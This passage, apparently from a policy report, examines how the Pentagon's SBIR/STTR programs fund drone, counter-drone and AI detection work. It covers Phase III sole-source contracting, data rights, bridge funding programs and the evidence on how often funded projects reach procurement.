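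The Army has bought Darkhive drones separately. HigherGov's *FA873023DB003-W51AA126FA084* (2026) records a $2.3 million order for quadcopter kits and marks it complete. The Army placed that order and a larger one under the same umbrella contract, whose number suggests it dates from 2023, and both carry the code for SBIR Phase III. Hoodline's *South Side Drone Upstart Snags Nearly $50 Million Pentagon Production Deal* (2026) found no detailed public delivery schedule for the larger order.

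Neither record mentions AI. The best description of how it might fit in is Latent AI's *Real-Time Tactical AI* (2025), a sales brochure that pairs the company's detection software with Darkhive's drones. The drone collects video, a model on a rugged computer picks out objects, and the detections appear on ATAK, a map application that soldiers carry on their phones. The soldiers then decide what to do. It is unclear whether the Army's order includes this model.

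Latent AI advertises that troops can modify and retrain the model in the field. This is sensible when an enemy changes vehicles or camouflage, but the model in use may then differ from any the Army has tested. The certification in the brochure covers the security of sensitive data, not the accuracy of detections.

Other SBIR companies are making it easier to distribute such changes. Ditto writes software that keeps devices synchronized when connections are poor. In a 2025 exercise with Australia, the software moved AI models from a command center to several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, according to AFWERX. In October 2026 Ditto announced a $17 million APFIT award to supply its platform across US Special Operations Command. One company can therefore build a system that detects targets while another, under a separate award, supplies the software that delivers its updates.

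### Interception

The Army's Coyote interceptor is derived from a small company's drone, but its connection to SBIR is hard to establish and its guidance appears to use little AI.

In 2004 the Office of Naval Research wrote a specification for a cheap, disposable drone that patrol aircraft could drop from their tubes for sonobuoys, the floating sensors that listen for submarines. Advanced Ceramics Research, a Tucson company, won a contract from the Navy's aircraft command and built the Coyote, which first flew in 2007. *Raytheon Coyote* (Parsch, 2006), a since-updated entry in a directory of American missiles, doesn't identify this as an SBIR contract, but *Hydronalix USVS Offer Simple, Affordable Solutions* (Lundquist, 2021) calls the Coyote one of the company founder's "SBIR successes".

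Navy small business money supported the company's other drone work. DVIDS's *Navy SBIR and STTR use Sensintel's High Tech Ceramics to improve UAVs* (2025) reports that the two programs paid to put wear-resistant ceramics into small drone engines. The company, by then called Sensintel, also won a $79,972 award for a magnetically quiet drone that fits in a sonobuoy tube, with Raytheon as a partner, according to Inknowvation's *Magnetically-quiet Expendable Sono-Launched Unmanned Aircraft System (MESL UAS)* (2014).

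That award is clearly an SBIR award, but it came seven years after the Coyote's first flight. Navy SBIR's *Magnetically-quiet Expendable Sono-Launched Unmanned Aircraft System (MESL UAS)* describes the project as drawing on Sensintel's earlier experience with such drones. Lundquist may well be right about the original contract, since the Navy was funding the company through SBIR, but no public contract record settles the matter.

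BAE Systems bought Advanced Ceramics Research in 2009, according to Inknowvation, and Raytheon eventually acquired the drone business. Raytheon added a warhead to the drone, and in 2019 the Army declared the first armed version ready for use as part of a counter-drone system called Howler.

The original Coyote was only modestly automated. Its lead design engineer explained in *Undersized drone maritime surveillance*, a 2006 article, that an operator chose an area, the drone flew there by GPS, and a person looked at the camera picture and decided what mattered. For the Army's interceptor version, a ground radar provides early warning and the precise tracking needed to aim. After launch, a radio-frequency seeker in the Coyote's nose acquires the incoming drone, and a proximity fuze sets off the warhead when the Coyote gets close.

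None of this requires machine learning, and neither Parsch nor Army Technology describes any. AI could still be used earlier in the process, for example to separate drones from birds in the radar data, but that would be part of the wider air defense system.

The current main version, Coyote Block 2, shares little with the small company's original design beyond the name and general shape, according to Parsch. It is a jet-powered missile that flies at 555 km/h, compared with 130 km/h for Block 1, and can turn back for another attempt if it misses. In December 2023 the Army announced plans to buy 6,000 Block 2 missiles. It also plans to buy at least 700 of Block 3, which disables drones with microwaves and can attack several in one flight.

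The Navy funded more ambitious autonomy for the Coyote outside the SBIR program. In 2021 it hired Raytheon to develop swarms of Coyotes that carry out strikes, initially committing $9.5 million. Raytheon competed for the contract under a general call for naval research, according to MilitaryLeak's *Raytheon Awarded Autonomous Swarm Strike Loitering Munitions Contract for US Navy* (2021). The Navy has since returned to SBIR for the Coyote's original job. Navy SBIR's *Expendable Sonobuoy-Launched Unmanned Aerial Vehicle for ASW Cued Search*, a 2025 topic, calls for a disposable drone that finds and classifies submarines by their magnetic traces.

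EpiSci's missile-tracking work can more fairly be called AI for interception. A missile flying at ten times the speed of sound quickly leaves one satellite's view and enters another's, so several satellites have to cooperate to track it. EpiSci's software would run on the satellites, detect and classify the missile, follow it, predict its path, and send a track to missile defenses. According to SpaceWatch.Global, Raytheon provides representative data on hypersonic targets for training and evaluation.

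Raytheon supplies the data for both training and evaluation, so if that data misrepresents how an enemy missile looks from orbit, the software will learn the error and score well for repeating it. It is unclear whether SBIR paid for this project.

The largest recent sums for interception are the Army's counter-drone contracts of September 2026. Together with a Pentagon task force, the Army chose ten companies for contracts worth up to $4.15 billion, but had committed only $50 million by the end of that month, about 1.2% of the total. The rest depends on future orders and on Congress. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*, lists the ceilings:

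| Company | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Allen Control Systems, Digital Force Technologies, DroneShield, L3Harris WESCAM, Napatree Technology, RADA Technologies, SRC | $500 million each |
| Echodyne, PVP Advanced EO Systems | $250 million each |
| SmartShooter | $150 million |

The article does not trace any of the ten to an earlier small business award. At least three are unlikely to have received one, because the programs are for small companies that are majority American-owned. L3Harris WESCAM belongs to one of the largest US defense contractors, DroneShield's parent is Australian, and SmartShooter is Israeli. Troops already have some SmartShooter equipment. In Army training in November 2025, a soldier used one of the company's rifle sights, which tracks small drones for the shooter.

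Searching the government's award database would be a start for the other seven, but the results could easily mislead. Companies change names, and the Coyote's developer has had at least three. An old award might have paid for something unrelated to what the Army is buying now, and officials have not named the products.

The 2026 APFIT list in GPS World's *DoD surpasses $2B in APFIT awards* presents the same difficulty. It includes $17.5 million for an Air Force project that covers a drone interceptor designed to limit collateral damage, and $11.35 million for a Navy counter-drone system called Drake. Connecting either of them to a small business award would require the contract numbers and a description of the software bought under those contracts.

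## From prototype to purchase

By the end of Phase II, a company usually has a prototype and no buyer. A military office that wants the product needs a legal way to buy it and a budget to pay for it. Phase III provides the legal route but not the money, so the Pentagon runs several other programs to provide funding. The conditions of these programs determine who has to vouch for AI software before the military pays for more of it, and how much that person has to know about its mistakes.

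### What Phase III allows

AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) describes Phase III as a "sole source authority". A contracting officer, the official who signs contracts for the government, can use it to buy directly from a company because of that company's earlier award. Phase III is not a third round of grants, and companies do not apply for it.

Federal law normally requires agencies to invite competing bids. Under the Small Business Administration's *SBIR/STTR Policy Directive*, the competitions for a company's Phase I and Phase II awards satisfy that requirement for any Phase III work that follows. If an agency wants a written justification for not inviting other bids, the contracting officer only has to state that the work qualifies as Phase III.

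Phase III work can be research, testing, production or services. The National Academies committee notes that there is no limit on the number, length or value of Phase III awards, and no deadline for making them. The buyer doesn't have to be the agency that paid for the research, and a subcontract under a large defense contractor can also count. The Navy could therefore buy a ship tracker in 2035 based on a study that the Air Force funded in 2026.

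A company can also outgrow the programs' size limits and still receive Phase III contracts, and its eligibility passes to a buyer. Ward & Berry's *SBA Amends SBIR/STTR Policy Directive*, a law firm's commentary, explains that a firm can qualify by formally taking over an earlier award or as the original company's "successor in interest". Without this rule, a company would lose part of its value when its founders sold it. But the rule also makes a small company's old awards an asset that a large contractor can buy.

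This reasoning is weakest when the production contract is much larger than the original award. A company may have won its only competition years earlier, when two or three reviewers preferred its proposal for a $150,000 feasibility study. A contracting officer can rely on that competition to justify a production contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The new work must still derive from the old, but the directive sets no numerical test for how closely.

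The exemption covers only competition, so a weapon must still go through any test or legal review that would otherwise apply. But the military loses the chance to compare products through bidding. An office that invites bids for a drone detector can run several products on the same recordings and see which one misses the most drones. With a single supplier, it gets no such comparison unless it arranges one.

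The Air Force adds its own conditions. AFWERX's *SBIR/STTR Phase II Transition Funding Increase and Post-Phase II Options* (2026) requires an existing Air Force or Space Force customer, a clear path to production, and technology "proven in relevant environments and/or" earlier prototypes that have demonstrated value. Because of the "and/or", a prototype can qualify without having worked in realistic conditions.

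Phase III awards use no SBIR money, so the authority to make them continued throughout the six-month lapse. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Air Force counted 438 Phase III transitions worth $8.1 billion in fiscal 2025.

Congress wants officials to use the authority more. The 2026 law requires training for contracting officers on the programs' missions, Phase III agreements, data rights and sole-source contracts. The training topics do not include how to judge a product's performance. The law also requires agencies to write model contracts and the Small Business Administration's representatives at purchasing offices to advocate for Phase III awards.

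### Who controls the software

The company also keeps considerable control over what it built with public money. SBIR data rights, which set how the government may use and share that work, cover nearly everything a company develops or generates under an award, apart from administrative and financial records.

The government may run, back up and modify the software, and combine it with other software. One agency can pass it to another after notifying the company. But the government generally can't show the software to outsiders without the company's written permission, or use it for manufacturing or procurement. In practice, the Army can't give a company's target detector to a rival and ask the rival to produce it more cheaply.

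A support contractor that signs a nondisclosure agreement can still evaluate the software for the government, correct its faults or adapt it. The government can also let outsiders see it for a few essential purposes, such as an emergency repair. Outside testers who don't fit one of these exceptions need the company's permission.

The directive is a little less restrictive about "technical data", meaning recorded scientific or technical information. The government can share it with outsiders for evaluation, and in some cases with foreign governments, if they sign a nondisclosure agreement. The category includes databases, so a set of labeled drone images collected under an award would probably count as technical data, while a program trained on them would probably count as software.

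Some information gets no such protection. The government has unlimited rights in descriptions of a product's form, fit and function, which a competitor needs to build a replacement that plugs into the same system. It also gets unlimited rights in anything the company forgets to mark as protected.

The protection for SBIR and STTR data lasts 20 years from the date of the contract, unless the company and the government later agree on a different period. When it ends, the government gets permanent "government purpose rights", which let it use the data, and authorize others to use them, for government work. These terms appear in *Rights in SBIR or STTR data*, part of the Pentagon's purchasing regulations (DFARS).

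Until recently, the protection period ended five years after the project did, but each follow-on contract extended it. Morrison Foerster's *DOD Updates Data Rights Regulations for SBIR/STTR Programs* (2025) points out that protection could continue indefinitely if a company kept winning Phase III awards. The Small Business Administration adopted the 20-year period in 2019, and the Pentagon added it to its regulations, effective January 2025.

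Data from older projects can stay under the extendable five-year rule, even if later contracts contain the 20-year clause. DFARS PGI's *Technical Data and Associated Rights*, the guidance that accompanies the regulations, gives the example of a 2016 contract whose data remain under the five-year rule through an unbroken series of follow-on contracts.

The difference between the two rules hardly matters for AI. If a company wins a contract in December 2026 to build software that recognizes drones, the government could give that version to a competitor in December 2046. By then the drones it recognizes will probably be obsolete. The version in service will contain newer work, and any of that work done under a later SBIR award, including a Phase III, has its own period of protection.

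The government also has little leverage to ask for more. A contracting officer can't make an award depend on the company giving up any of these rights, and can negotiate for extra rights only after signing the contract. This protects small startups, which would otherwise accept whatever terms the Pentagon offered. But the law permits a purchase without competition, and the data rights then make competition difficult because nobody else may copy the product.

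The rights are also useful only for what the company delivers. Suppose a base finds that its detector keeps missing a new type of drone. If the contract included the source code and training images, government engineers could retrain the detector themselves. If it included only a finished program, they would have the right to modify it but no easy way to do so, and would have to go back to the company.

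Many AI products mix publicly and privately funded work. A company that adapts a commercial product for the Air Force would normally license the original to the government on its usual commercial terms, while SBIR data rights would apply to the adaptation. An office that wants to examine the whole product may have to check several sets of terms.

### Money to reach a buyer

Military offices plan their budgets years ahead, so an officer who likes a prototype in 2026 may have no money for it until 2028. The Pentagon's bridge programs fund work during that gap, usually on the condition that another funder also contributes.

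The Air Force and Space Force programs, TACFI and STRATFI, are the most established. A company can apply from 90 days into its Phase II project until two years after finishing it, but a government employee has to submit the application. The two programs differ mainly in size and matching funds, according to AFWERX's *Frequently Asked Questions Program Year 2026 STRATFI/TACFI Program*.

A TACFI needs one matching dollar for each program dollar, and the match can come entirely from private investors. A STRATFI needs two dollars from other government budgets for each program dollar, or one from government and two from investors. If the program contributes the maximum of $15 million, the project has $45 million in total under the first option and $60 million under the second. A company can receive only one STRATFI in its lifetime.

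The matching money has to be cash, so a company can't count donated equipment or staff time. Private money can be an investment, financing or advance sales, according to AFWERX's *PY26.2 TACFI Program Matching Funds Guidance*, and must reach the company before the award. The Air Force also screens the investors.

In the 2025 round, the Air Force and Space Force selected 27 STRATFI and 88 TACFI projects. AFWERX's *Strategic & Tactical Funding Increase Program* (2026) reports $499 million from small business programs and $556 million in matching government funds. It lists private matching funds as "$768", presumably in millions. If so, the small business programs provided a little over a quarter of the total.

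The Space Force's latest round was more concentrated, with 11 companies selected in August 2026 for STRATFI projects worth $562.5 million in total, or about $51 million each on average. Private investors supplied $245 million of that, according to Space Systems Command's *SpaceWERX Selects 11 Companies to Power the Next Generation of Space Capabilities*.

The Air Force now applies its new priorities, such as weapons technology and defense against drones, to the smaller of these awards too. Under AFWERX's *Notice of Opportunity* (2026) for the June 2026 TACFI round, the Air Force will consider other projects only if it has money left.

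Applicants for that round had to submit an ownership table, funding letters, a description of the product and its value, and a plan for the later purchase. They also had to disclose foreign ties. The notice does not require independent test results, though a company could include some in its product description.

The Pentagon launched a department-wide program, Accelerated Research for Transition (ART), in April 2026. ART matches dollar for dollar the money that a military program puts into a Phase II project it sponsors, but not money from large contractors. The sponsor must commit to using the technology and sign an agreement on how it will buy and integrate it. The Department of War's *ART Program Overview* calls ART "a technology pull program", as opposed to one that develops technology before finding a customer.

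ART requires a sponsor, which avoids a problem with open topics, where a company can finish its prototype before anyone has agreed to use it. ART also encourages sponsors to look through older SBIR and STTR projects for something useful. This could be a sensible way to reuse public research, but an old recognition program will have learned from old pictures, so a sponsor would need to check it against current equipment.

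APFIT, the fund for innovative technologies that paid for Darkhive's large order, comes later in the process. It gives $10 million to $50 million for a first production run. It is open to small companies and to others that don't usually work for the military, whether or not they have held an SBIR award. The Pentagon selects projects each year using criteria that include their effect on troops, plans for upkeep and usefulness to several services, according to APFIT. The fund began in fiscal 2022, and its total awards passed $2 billion in July 2026 with a round of 24 projects (MeriTalk, 2026).

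Some of this money buys weapons directly. In fiscal 2026 the Marine Corps received $35 million for a cheap munition called Gremlin and $20 million for an autonomous ground vehicle for air defense, according to the Department of War. GPS World reports that US Special Operations Command received $31 million for Unruly, a drone that attacks by crashing into its target.

APFIT exists to buy products that have completed development. That condition makes sense for a battery, but software rarely stops changing. AFWERX nevertheless describes Darkhive's APFIT award as support for the "continued development" of the company's systems. As with models that troops retrain in the field, the version in use may no longer be the one that was tested.

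### The terms of a Strategic Breakthrough Award

The largest bridge awards are also the newest. To qualify for the Pentagon's awards, a company needs matching money, a senior official's commitment to budget for the product, and at least one previous Phase II award.

Suppose a company asks for the maximum:

| Part of the project | Amount |
|---|---|
| Strategic Breakthrough Award | $30 million |
| Matching money required | $30 million |
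| Part of the match that must be new Pentagon money (20%) | At least $6 million |
| Part of the match that can come from investors or other federal agencies | Up to $24 million |
| Total for the project | $60 million |

The government therefore pays at least $36 million of the $60 million. A company that asks for $10 million needs $10 million in matching money, at least $2 million of it from the Pentagon.

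Companies also can't count funding they already have toward the match, according to the Department of the Navy SBIR/STTR Program's *Transitions Newsletter* (2026). Under the statute, the money must arrive "as a result of" the award, so investors and military offices have to promise it before they know whether the company will win. The statute's wording excludes only Phase I and Phase II money from the match, so a new Phase III contract from the Pentagon could supply the $6 million.

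The statute caps an agency's total spending on these awards at 0.50% of its "extramural budget for research or research and development". The money comes out of the agency's SBIR funds, which are 3.2% of the same budget, so the cap equals about 16% of those funds. The Congressional Research Service summary implies that the 0.50% applies to SBIR funds alone, which would make the cap about 31 times smaller. *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, states the cap correctly.

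An agency that spends up to the cap has almost a sixth less money for everyone else. One award at the maximum costs as much as 200 average Phase I studies at the Pentagon. The larger award may be worth it, since feasibility studies that lead nowhere don't protect anyone, but far more money then depends on a single decision.

The statute is vague about how to establish that a product works. The company must show that its technology is "an effective solution, as determined by market research". Market research usually means finding out which products exist, what they cost and who supplies them. It can show that no competitor offers a better detector, but it doesn't measure how often the company's detector mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher. The Pentagon's awards also require "a necessary level of readiness", which the statute does not define.

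The Air Force's version is somewhat stricter. AFWERX's *Frequently Asked Questions PY26.3.2 SBT Program* requires the company to have successfully completed its Phase II project and the new work to be directly related to it. The technology must also fit one of the Pentagon's critical technology areas or a validated operational requirement. Evaluators consider "technical merit" and "transition readiness". The documents applicants should prepare include market research and commitment letters, but not a test report.

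The agency has to sign the contract within 90 days of receiving the proposal, half the time allowed for an ordinary award. A shorter review is defensible for a company the military already knows, but it leaves very little time for a new trial. Reviewers will therefore mostly have to rely on evidence from Phase II, which the company itself may have produced.

The next table compares who in the military must commit to the product under each of the five programs, and what each program's published terms require on performance.

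| Program | Who must commit | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| TACFI | A user and a customer, each represented by a colonel or civilian equivalent | A description of the product and its value |
| STRATFI | The head or deputy of a major command, program executive office or similar body | A "successful" Phase II project |
| ART | A sponsoring program, which matches the money | No stated measure |
| Strategic Breakthrough Award | A program acquisition executive or someone more senior | Market research and a "necessary" readiness level |
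| APFIT | A military service, command or agency | Completed development |

All five rely heavily on the judgment of people who control budgets or will use the product. If a colonel or a program office will endorse or fund a product, somebody probably wants it. This is a decent test of demand, and it would have stopped many projects that had no user. But a colonel who has seen only the developer's demonstration doesn't know the product's error rate, and neither does an investor, who mainly cares whether the company will make money.

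### How a training drone became a combat aircraft

Anduril's FQ-44A, a drone that flies alongside crewed fighters, began with a small business award. In 2019 Blue Force Technologies, a small company in North Carolina, started SBIR work on Fury, an uncrewed aircraft that would play the enemy in pilot training. Air forces spend many expensive flying hours having their own pilots imitate opponents, and a drone could do this for less money.

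In 2023 the Air Force dropped the project before Fury had flown. By the grant programs' standards this was a failure, because the government had paid for the research and no military office wanted to buy the result. But Anduril, a much larger defense technology company, bought Blue Force that September and entered a version of Fury in a different Air Force program, Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

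The Air Force began that program's first round with five companies. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build aircraft. Anduril's prototype, the YFQ-44A (the "Y" marks a prototype), first flew in October 2025. In June 2026, seven years after the first SBIR work, Anduril won a production contract for the FQ-44A.

SBIR money paid for early work on the aircraft. The Air Force chose the aircraft and its mission autonomy software separately so that it could change one without replacing the other, and it picked Shield AI's Hivemind for Anduril's prototype. Blue Force's awards therefore justify crediting the small business program with part of the airframe, but not with the AI that flies the missions.

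Phase III had no visible role in the aircraft's success. If Anduril counts as Blue Force's successor, the Air Force could have awarded it a contract without competition for work derived from Fury, despite Anduril's size. Instead the Air Force held a competition, which gave it two aircraft to compare.

Under the Small Business Administration's directive, work derived from an earlier SBIR award has Phase III status and SBIR data rights even when the company wins it in competition. If the production contract meets that test, Blue Force's original designs may stay protected for a long time. A Pentagon contract from 2019 would probably contain the old five-year clause, so each follow-on contract could delay when the Air Force may show those designs to another manufacturer.

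In SBIR records alone, the project appears to end in 2023. The 2026 law should make such histories easier to follow. It orders changes to the federal contract database so that officials must report whether a contract, SBIR or not, uses technology funded by SBIR or STTR. For Phase II and Phase III contracts, they must also cite the number of the earlier award. For an aircraft like the FQ-44A, this will work only if the contracting officer knows that a company Anduril bought three years earlier had designed a training drone.

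## How often funded work reaches the forces

The FQ-44A took seven years to get from a small business award to a production contract, and few projects get that far. Nobody knows exactly how many do, because the Pentagon has no complete record of what happens to projects after Phase II.

Researchers check whether funded companies win later defense contracts, reasoning that the military keeps paying companies whose work it wants. They learn a fair amount this way about which companies stay in the defense business, but much less about which technologies the forces use.

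### Following the companies

The National Academies committee identified 5,919 companies that won at least one SBIR or STTR award from the Pentagon between 2012 and 2020. It then searched public spending records for other federal contracts that the same companies won in those years, and used three stand-ins for Phase III:

- procurement contracts from the Pentagon, which buy products and services other than research
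- Pentagon research contracts above $1.5 million
- the two added together

The committee chose a minimum of $1.5 million because that was more than a Phase II award paid at the time and close to the median for contracts that officials had labeled Phase III. It seems to have applied the same minimum to procurement in its main analysis. If so, the analysis would leave out a base's purchase of $300,000 of software.

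About 63% of the companies went on to win other federal money, and more than half of these got it from the Pentagon. Of the companies with other Pentagon money, 85% had research contracts rather than procurement contracts. Probably only about 5% to 9% of all funded companies sold the Pentagon anything except research. The committee gives 15% as the share of all funded companies with procurement contracts, but since 15% and 85% add up to 100%, the 15% is more likely a share of the companies that won other Pentagon money.

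The committee warns against reading this as failure. A product may need years of testing before anyone buys it, and many small companies sell through larger contractors, in sales that public records often miss. The committee also had no access to classified contracts. These are fair points, and nine years is a short window for a company that won its first award in 2018. Still, the committee "rarely found evidence of direct procurement", and procurement is what most people would mean by reaching the forces.

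Between 2012 and 2020 the Pentagon spent $13.5 billion on Phase I and Phase II awards, and the companies that received them won $59.2 billion in other Pentagon contracts, or about $4.40 for every dollar of awards. The committee stresses that this isn't a return on investment, because the $59.2 billion is further Pentagon spending.

The ratio also covers everything these companies sold to the Pentagon, whether or not it grew out of an award. If a company receives $1 million to build software that recognizes vehicles and later earns $20 million repairing radios, all $20 million counts. Nobody has calculated the same ratio for the Pentagon's other research programs, so there is no benchmark.

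By 2020, companies that had ever won a small business research award made up nearly one-third of companies with Pentagon research contracts but received slightly more than 10% of the research money. Both shares had grown over the decade. The programs are a common way into defense work. Of the funded companies that won a large Pentagon contract, 92% had won their small business award first.

The committee also compared the funded companies with more than 34,000 others that had done research for the federal government without such an award. The funded companies were about 20 percentage points more likely to have a Pentagon contract and 28 points more likely to have a research contract. Companies with five or more Phase I awards did much better than those with one or two, which is relevant to the dispute over repeat winners.

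This comparison shows a correlation, as the committee says. It is fair only if the other companies also wanted to sell to the Pentagon, but one that tests drinking water for a civilian agency may have nothing the military would buy. The funded companies were also younger, and more likely to hold patents and attract private investors. Some of them would probably have won defense contracts without the grants.

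An older survey comes closer to following projects instead of companies. TechLink, working for the Pentagon, asked companies about the outcome of each Phase II project awarded from 1995 to 2012 and got answers for 97% of them. Gaster (2025) reports in *Strategic Options for the DOD SBIR Program* that 58% of the projects led to sales, but military products and services made up only about a quarter of total sales. Military sales came to $27.5 billion, a little under twice what the Pentagon had spent on the awards.

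The 58% figure is the best available estimate of how often a project leads to a sale. But it relies on the companies' own accounts and counts any sale, however small, as a success. It also covers awards that predate nearly all of the AI in use today.

Gaster adds that projects take about seven years on average from the start of Phase II to their first sales. Software probably reaches sales sooner than hardware, but many of the AI projects funded since 2022 are still too recent to judge.

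### Why Phase III and readiness go unrecorded

The committee needed substitutes for the official Phase III label because the label is unreliable. The Small Business Administration tracks Phase I and Phase II awards, but each service defines and codes Phase III contracts in its own way. Often the words "Phase III" appear only in a contract's description or an internal note.

The main federal contract database has a field for Phase III, but as of 2025 officials could leave it blank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded in September 2025 that Phase III data were "limited and not reliable enough" to compare the results of open and conventional topics. The database also omits Phase I and Phase II awards that agencies made as grants, so it may have no record of the earlier award behind a later contract.

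Gaster blames the missing labels on contracting officers, who change jobs often and get little training on the programs. A company may have to press for the label together with the office that sponsored its research, and many companies don't try. Gaster's paper appears on the website of a small business trade group, which has an interest in showing that the programs achieve more than the records suggest. But the National Academies committee agrees that official labels substantially undercount the technologies that moved beyond the programs.

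Acquisitions like those of EpiSci and Blue Force make more of the funded work that reaches the forces hard to trace, because officials often don't label the buyer's later contracts as Phase III. According to Gaster, other companies had bought 2,120 SBIR firms by 2024, including 43 bought by the communications contractor L3. The National Academies committee found that top defense contractors made nearly 20% of the acquisitions of Pentagon-funded companies.

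The reporting rules in the 2026 law deal with part of this. The text that CustomsMobile reprints covers subcontracts as well as direct contracts, so officials would have to report when a large contractor's supplier uses technology from the programs. The rules will do little for contracts already recorded.

Officials could also measure progress by rating each project's technology readiness level at the start and the end. NASA has done this for about 15 years, and roughly 70% of its projects moved from level 3 or 4 to somewhere between 4 and 6. The Pentagon requires readiness assessments for its major programs, but it doesn't collect the ratings uniformly for small business projects.

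The National Academies committee cites the only estimate for a military service, a 2013 study of the Navy. In that study, small companies made the earliest steps up the scale more cheaply than large ones, but the advantage disappeared at higher levels. The committee also cites an estimate that taking a component from level 3 to level 6 costs about $20 million and takes five years. That's more than nine times the Air Force's current maximum for an ordinary Phase II award, so most projects would need other money to reach level 6.

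### What winning an award changes

The figures so far can't separate the effect of an award from the quality of the companies that win. The Navy's figures on its coaching program for Phase II companies have the same problem. According to the Department of the Navy SBIR/STTR Program, companies that took part had 17% better Phase III results than those that didn't. But companies chose whether to join, and those that did may already have been keener to sell to the Navy.

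In the abstract of *Opening Up Military Innovation* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025), Howell, Rathje and colleagues conclude that open Air Force awards increase both commercial innovation and the military's adoption of technology, while conventional awards do neither. The team had access to records that the Air Force does not publish, including the scores of companies that lost, because Rathje worked for the Air Force and Howell held an unpaid government position for the research.

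The method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares companies just above and just below the Air Force's funding cutoff. Several evaluators independently score each proposal on the three basic criteria. The Air Force then ranks the proposals within a topic by total score and funds them from the top until the money runs out. Proposals on either side of the cutoff are almost equally good, so if the companies just above it later do better as a group, the award is the likely reason.

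Comparing companies on either side of the award cutoff is not valid if evaluators can push a favorite over it. Howell and colleagues found no suspicious cluster of companies just above the cutoff. Companies on either side also had similar contracts, patents and investment before the award. For 81% of applicants, at least one partial score was more in line with the opposite result, which suggests that no single evaluator controlled the outcome.

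The main sample has 2,283 companies that applied for Phase I awards between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one before. The Air Force ran open and conventional topics side by side for part of that period, so the researchers could estimate both effects together. Leaving out the adjustments for rank and score, the model is:

chance of a later contract = *a* + *b*₁ × (won) + *b*₂ × (won an open topic)

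Here *b*₁ is the effect of winning a conventional topic, and *b*₁ + *b*₂ is the effect of winning an open one. Winning an open topic raised the chance of a later defense contract outside the small business programs by 11.4 percentage points (*b*₁ = −8.6, *b*₂ = +20.0). The table gives the other estimates from Howell and colleagues' manuscript of October 2024.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open topic | Effect of winning a conventional topic |
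|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside SBIR and STTR | +11.4 points | −8.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | About +12 points | None |
| Any patent | +8.9 points | Negative, weakly significant |
| Patent of above-median originality | +7 points | None |
| More SBIR awards | None | Positive, about three times the sample average, weakly significant |

About one company in six in the sample later won a defense contract of this kind, so a rise of 11.4 points is large. It's also surprising, because an open Phase I award paid only about $50,000, compared with $150,000 for a conventional one. Howell and colleagues think the money matters less than the chance to find a military customer, which a startup can then show to investors. The last row of the table shows what they call "lock-in", in which a conventional award mainly leads to more awards from the same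 program.

Open topics attract more startups from places like Silicon Valley, which could explain the gap. The researchers tested this in several ways, most convincingly with 507 companies that had applied to conventional topics before they applied to an open one. Among these companies, winning the open topic still raised the chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points. Conventional topics also did better on patents when the Air Force had worded them more loosely.

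This is the strongest evidence that any part of the program changes what happens to companies, but the researchers advise caution about the size of the 11.4-point estimate because its margin of error is wide. The result covers only first-time winners of Phase I awards in one service. A separate analysis found no effect from winning a Phase II award. For the years before open topics existed, the researchers found no benefit from conventional awards except further SBIR awards.

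It's also unclear how well the result applies to the open topics other services now run. The Air Force's original version gave companies no direction on technology, but GAO judged that more than half of the Pentagon's open topics in fiscal 2023 were "somewhat narrow", much like its conventional ones. GAO also found that the Pentagon's conventional Phase I awards were more likely than open ones to lead to Phase II. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a company can skip Phase II and win a contract elsewhere, but it shows that judgments of open topics depend on which outcome a researcher measures.

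The study's biggest limit, which the National Academies review shares, is that it treats a later defense contract as a sign that the military adopted the technology, though the contract may not involve the technology that the award paid for. Howell and colleagues write, "What links them is the firm, not the technology", and explain that they lacked the contract summaries to check.

Anduril's first government contract was an open-topic award from the Air Force in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in military contracts, and in 2024 the Air Force chose the company to build a combat drone, the FQ-44A, which grew out of Blue Force's awards. Howell and colleagues present Anduril's record as a success for open topics, but tracing the company's later contracts would credit the FQ-44A to the 2019 award, which had nothing to do with its design.

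### What the Air Force counts

The Air Force's own figures look much better. It reported 438 Phase III transitions worth $8.1 billion in fiscal 2025, compared with $1.4 billion in new small business awards that year. Clouse also gives a 35% rate of transition to Air Force customer funding and describes the results as progress "from prototype to operational use". The announcement doesn't define "transition".

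The figure is harder to interpret beside other official counts. AFWERX's *FY2024 Annual Report* (2025) covers the year before. *Astute financial management leads to $82.9 billion Fiscal Year 2025 execution* (Alia-Novobilski) reports the results of Air Force Materiel Command, which handles about three-quarters of the service's contract spending.

| Source | Fiscal year | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
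| AFWERX | 2023 | 420 contracts | Not given |
| AFWERX | 2024 | 470 companies | $1.44 billion |
| Clouse | 2025 | 438 transitions | $8.1 billion |
| Alia-Novobilski | 2025 | Not given | $2.85 billion in new contracts |

Between 2024 and 2025, the number of Phase III contracts fell slightly while their total value rose more than fivefold. The average contract grew from about $3 million to more than $18 million. The $8.1 billion total for 2025 exceeds the $7.5 billion that AFWERX had reported a year earlier for all Phase III contracts since it began. Something other than steady progress must explain the jump. A graphic in the 2024 report lists that year's contracts at $144 billion, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point.

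A likely explanation is that some of the value consists of ceilings, like those on the Army's counter-drone contracts. In 2023 the software company Rise8 won a contract with an initial ceiling of $100 million, according to AFWERX. A total based on ceilings would include the full $100 million at signing, even if the first order were worth $2 million. One or two very large contracts could have the same effect. So could including sales to other agencies, as AFWERX did in 2024, which might also explain part of the gap with Materiel Command's $2.85 billion.

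The number of transitions depends just as much on whether one counts companies or contracts. AFWERX compares 470 companies in one year with 420 contracts in another. It also reports that Lumena, which makes a stress-training system for aircrew, received 21 Phase III contracts between 2022 and 2025, so Lumena would count once in a tally of companies but 21 times in a tally of contracts. Those contracts were worth about $2.75 million in total, or an average of $131,000 each.

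The 35% rate has no stated denominator. Dividing 438 transitions by the year's 1,049 new contracts gives 42%, so the Air Force must have calculated its rate differently. The rate measures customer funding, which is a reasonable sign of demand but can also pay for more research.

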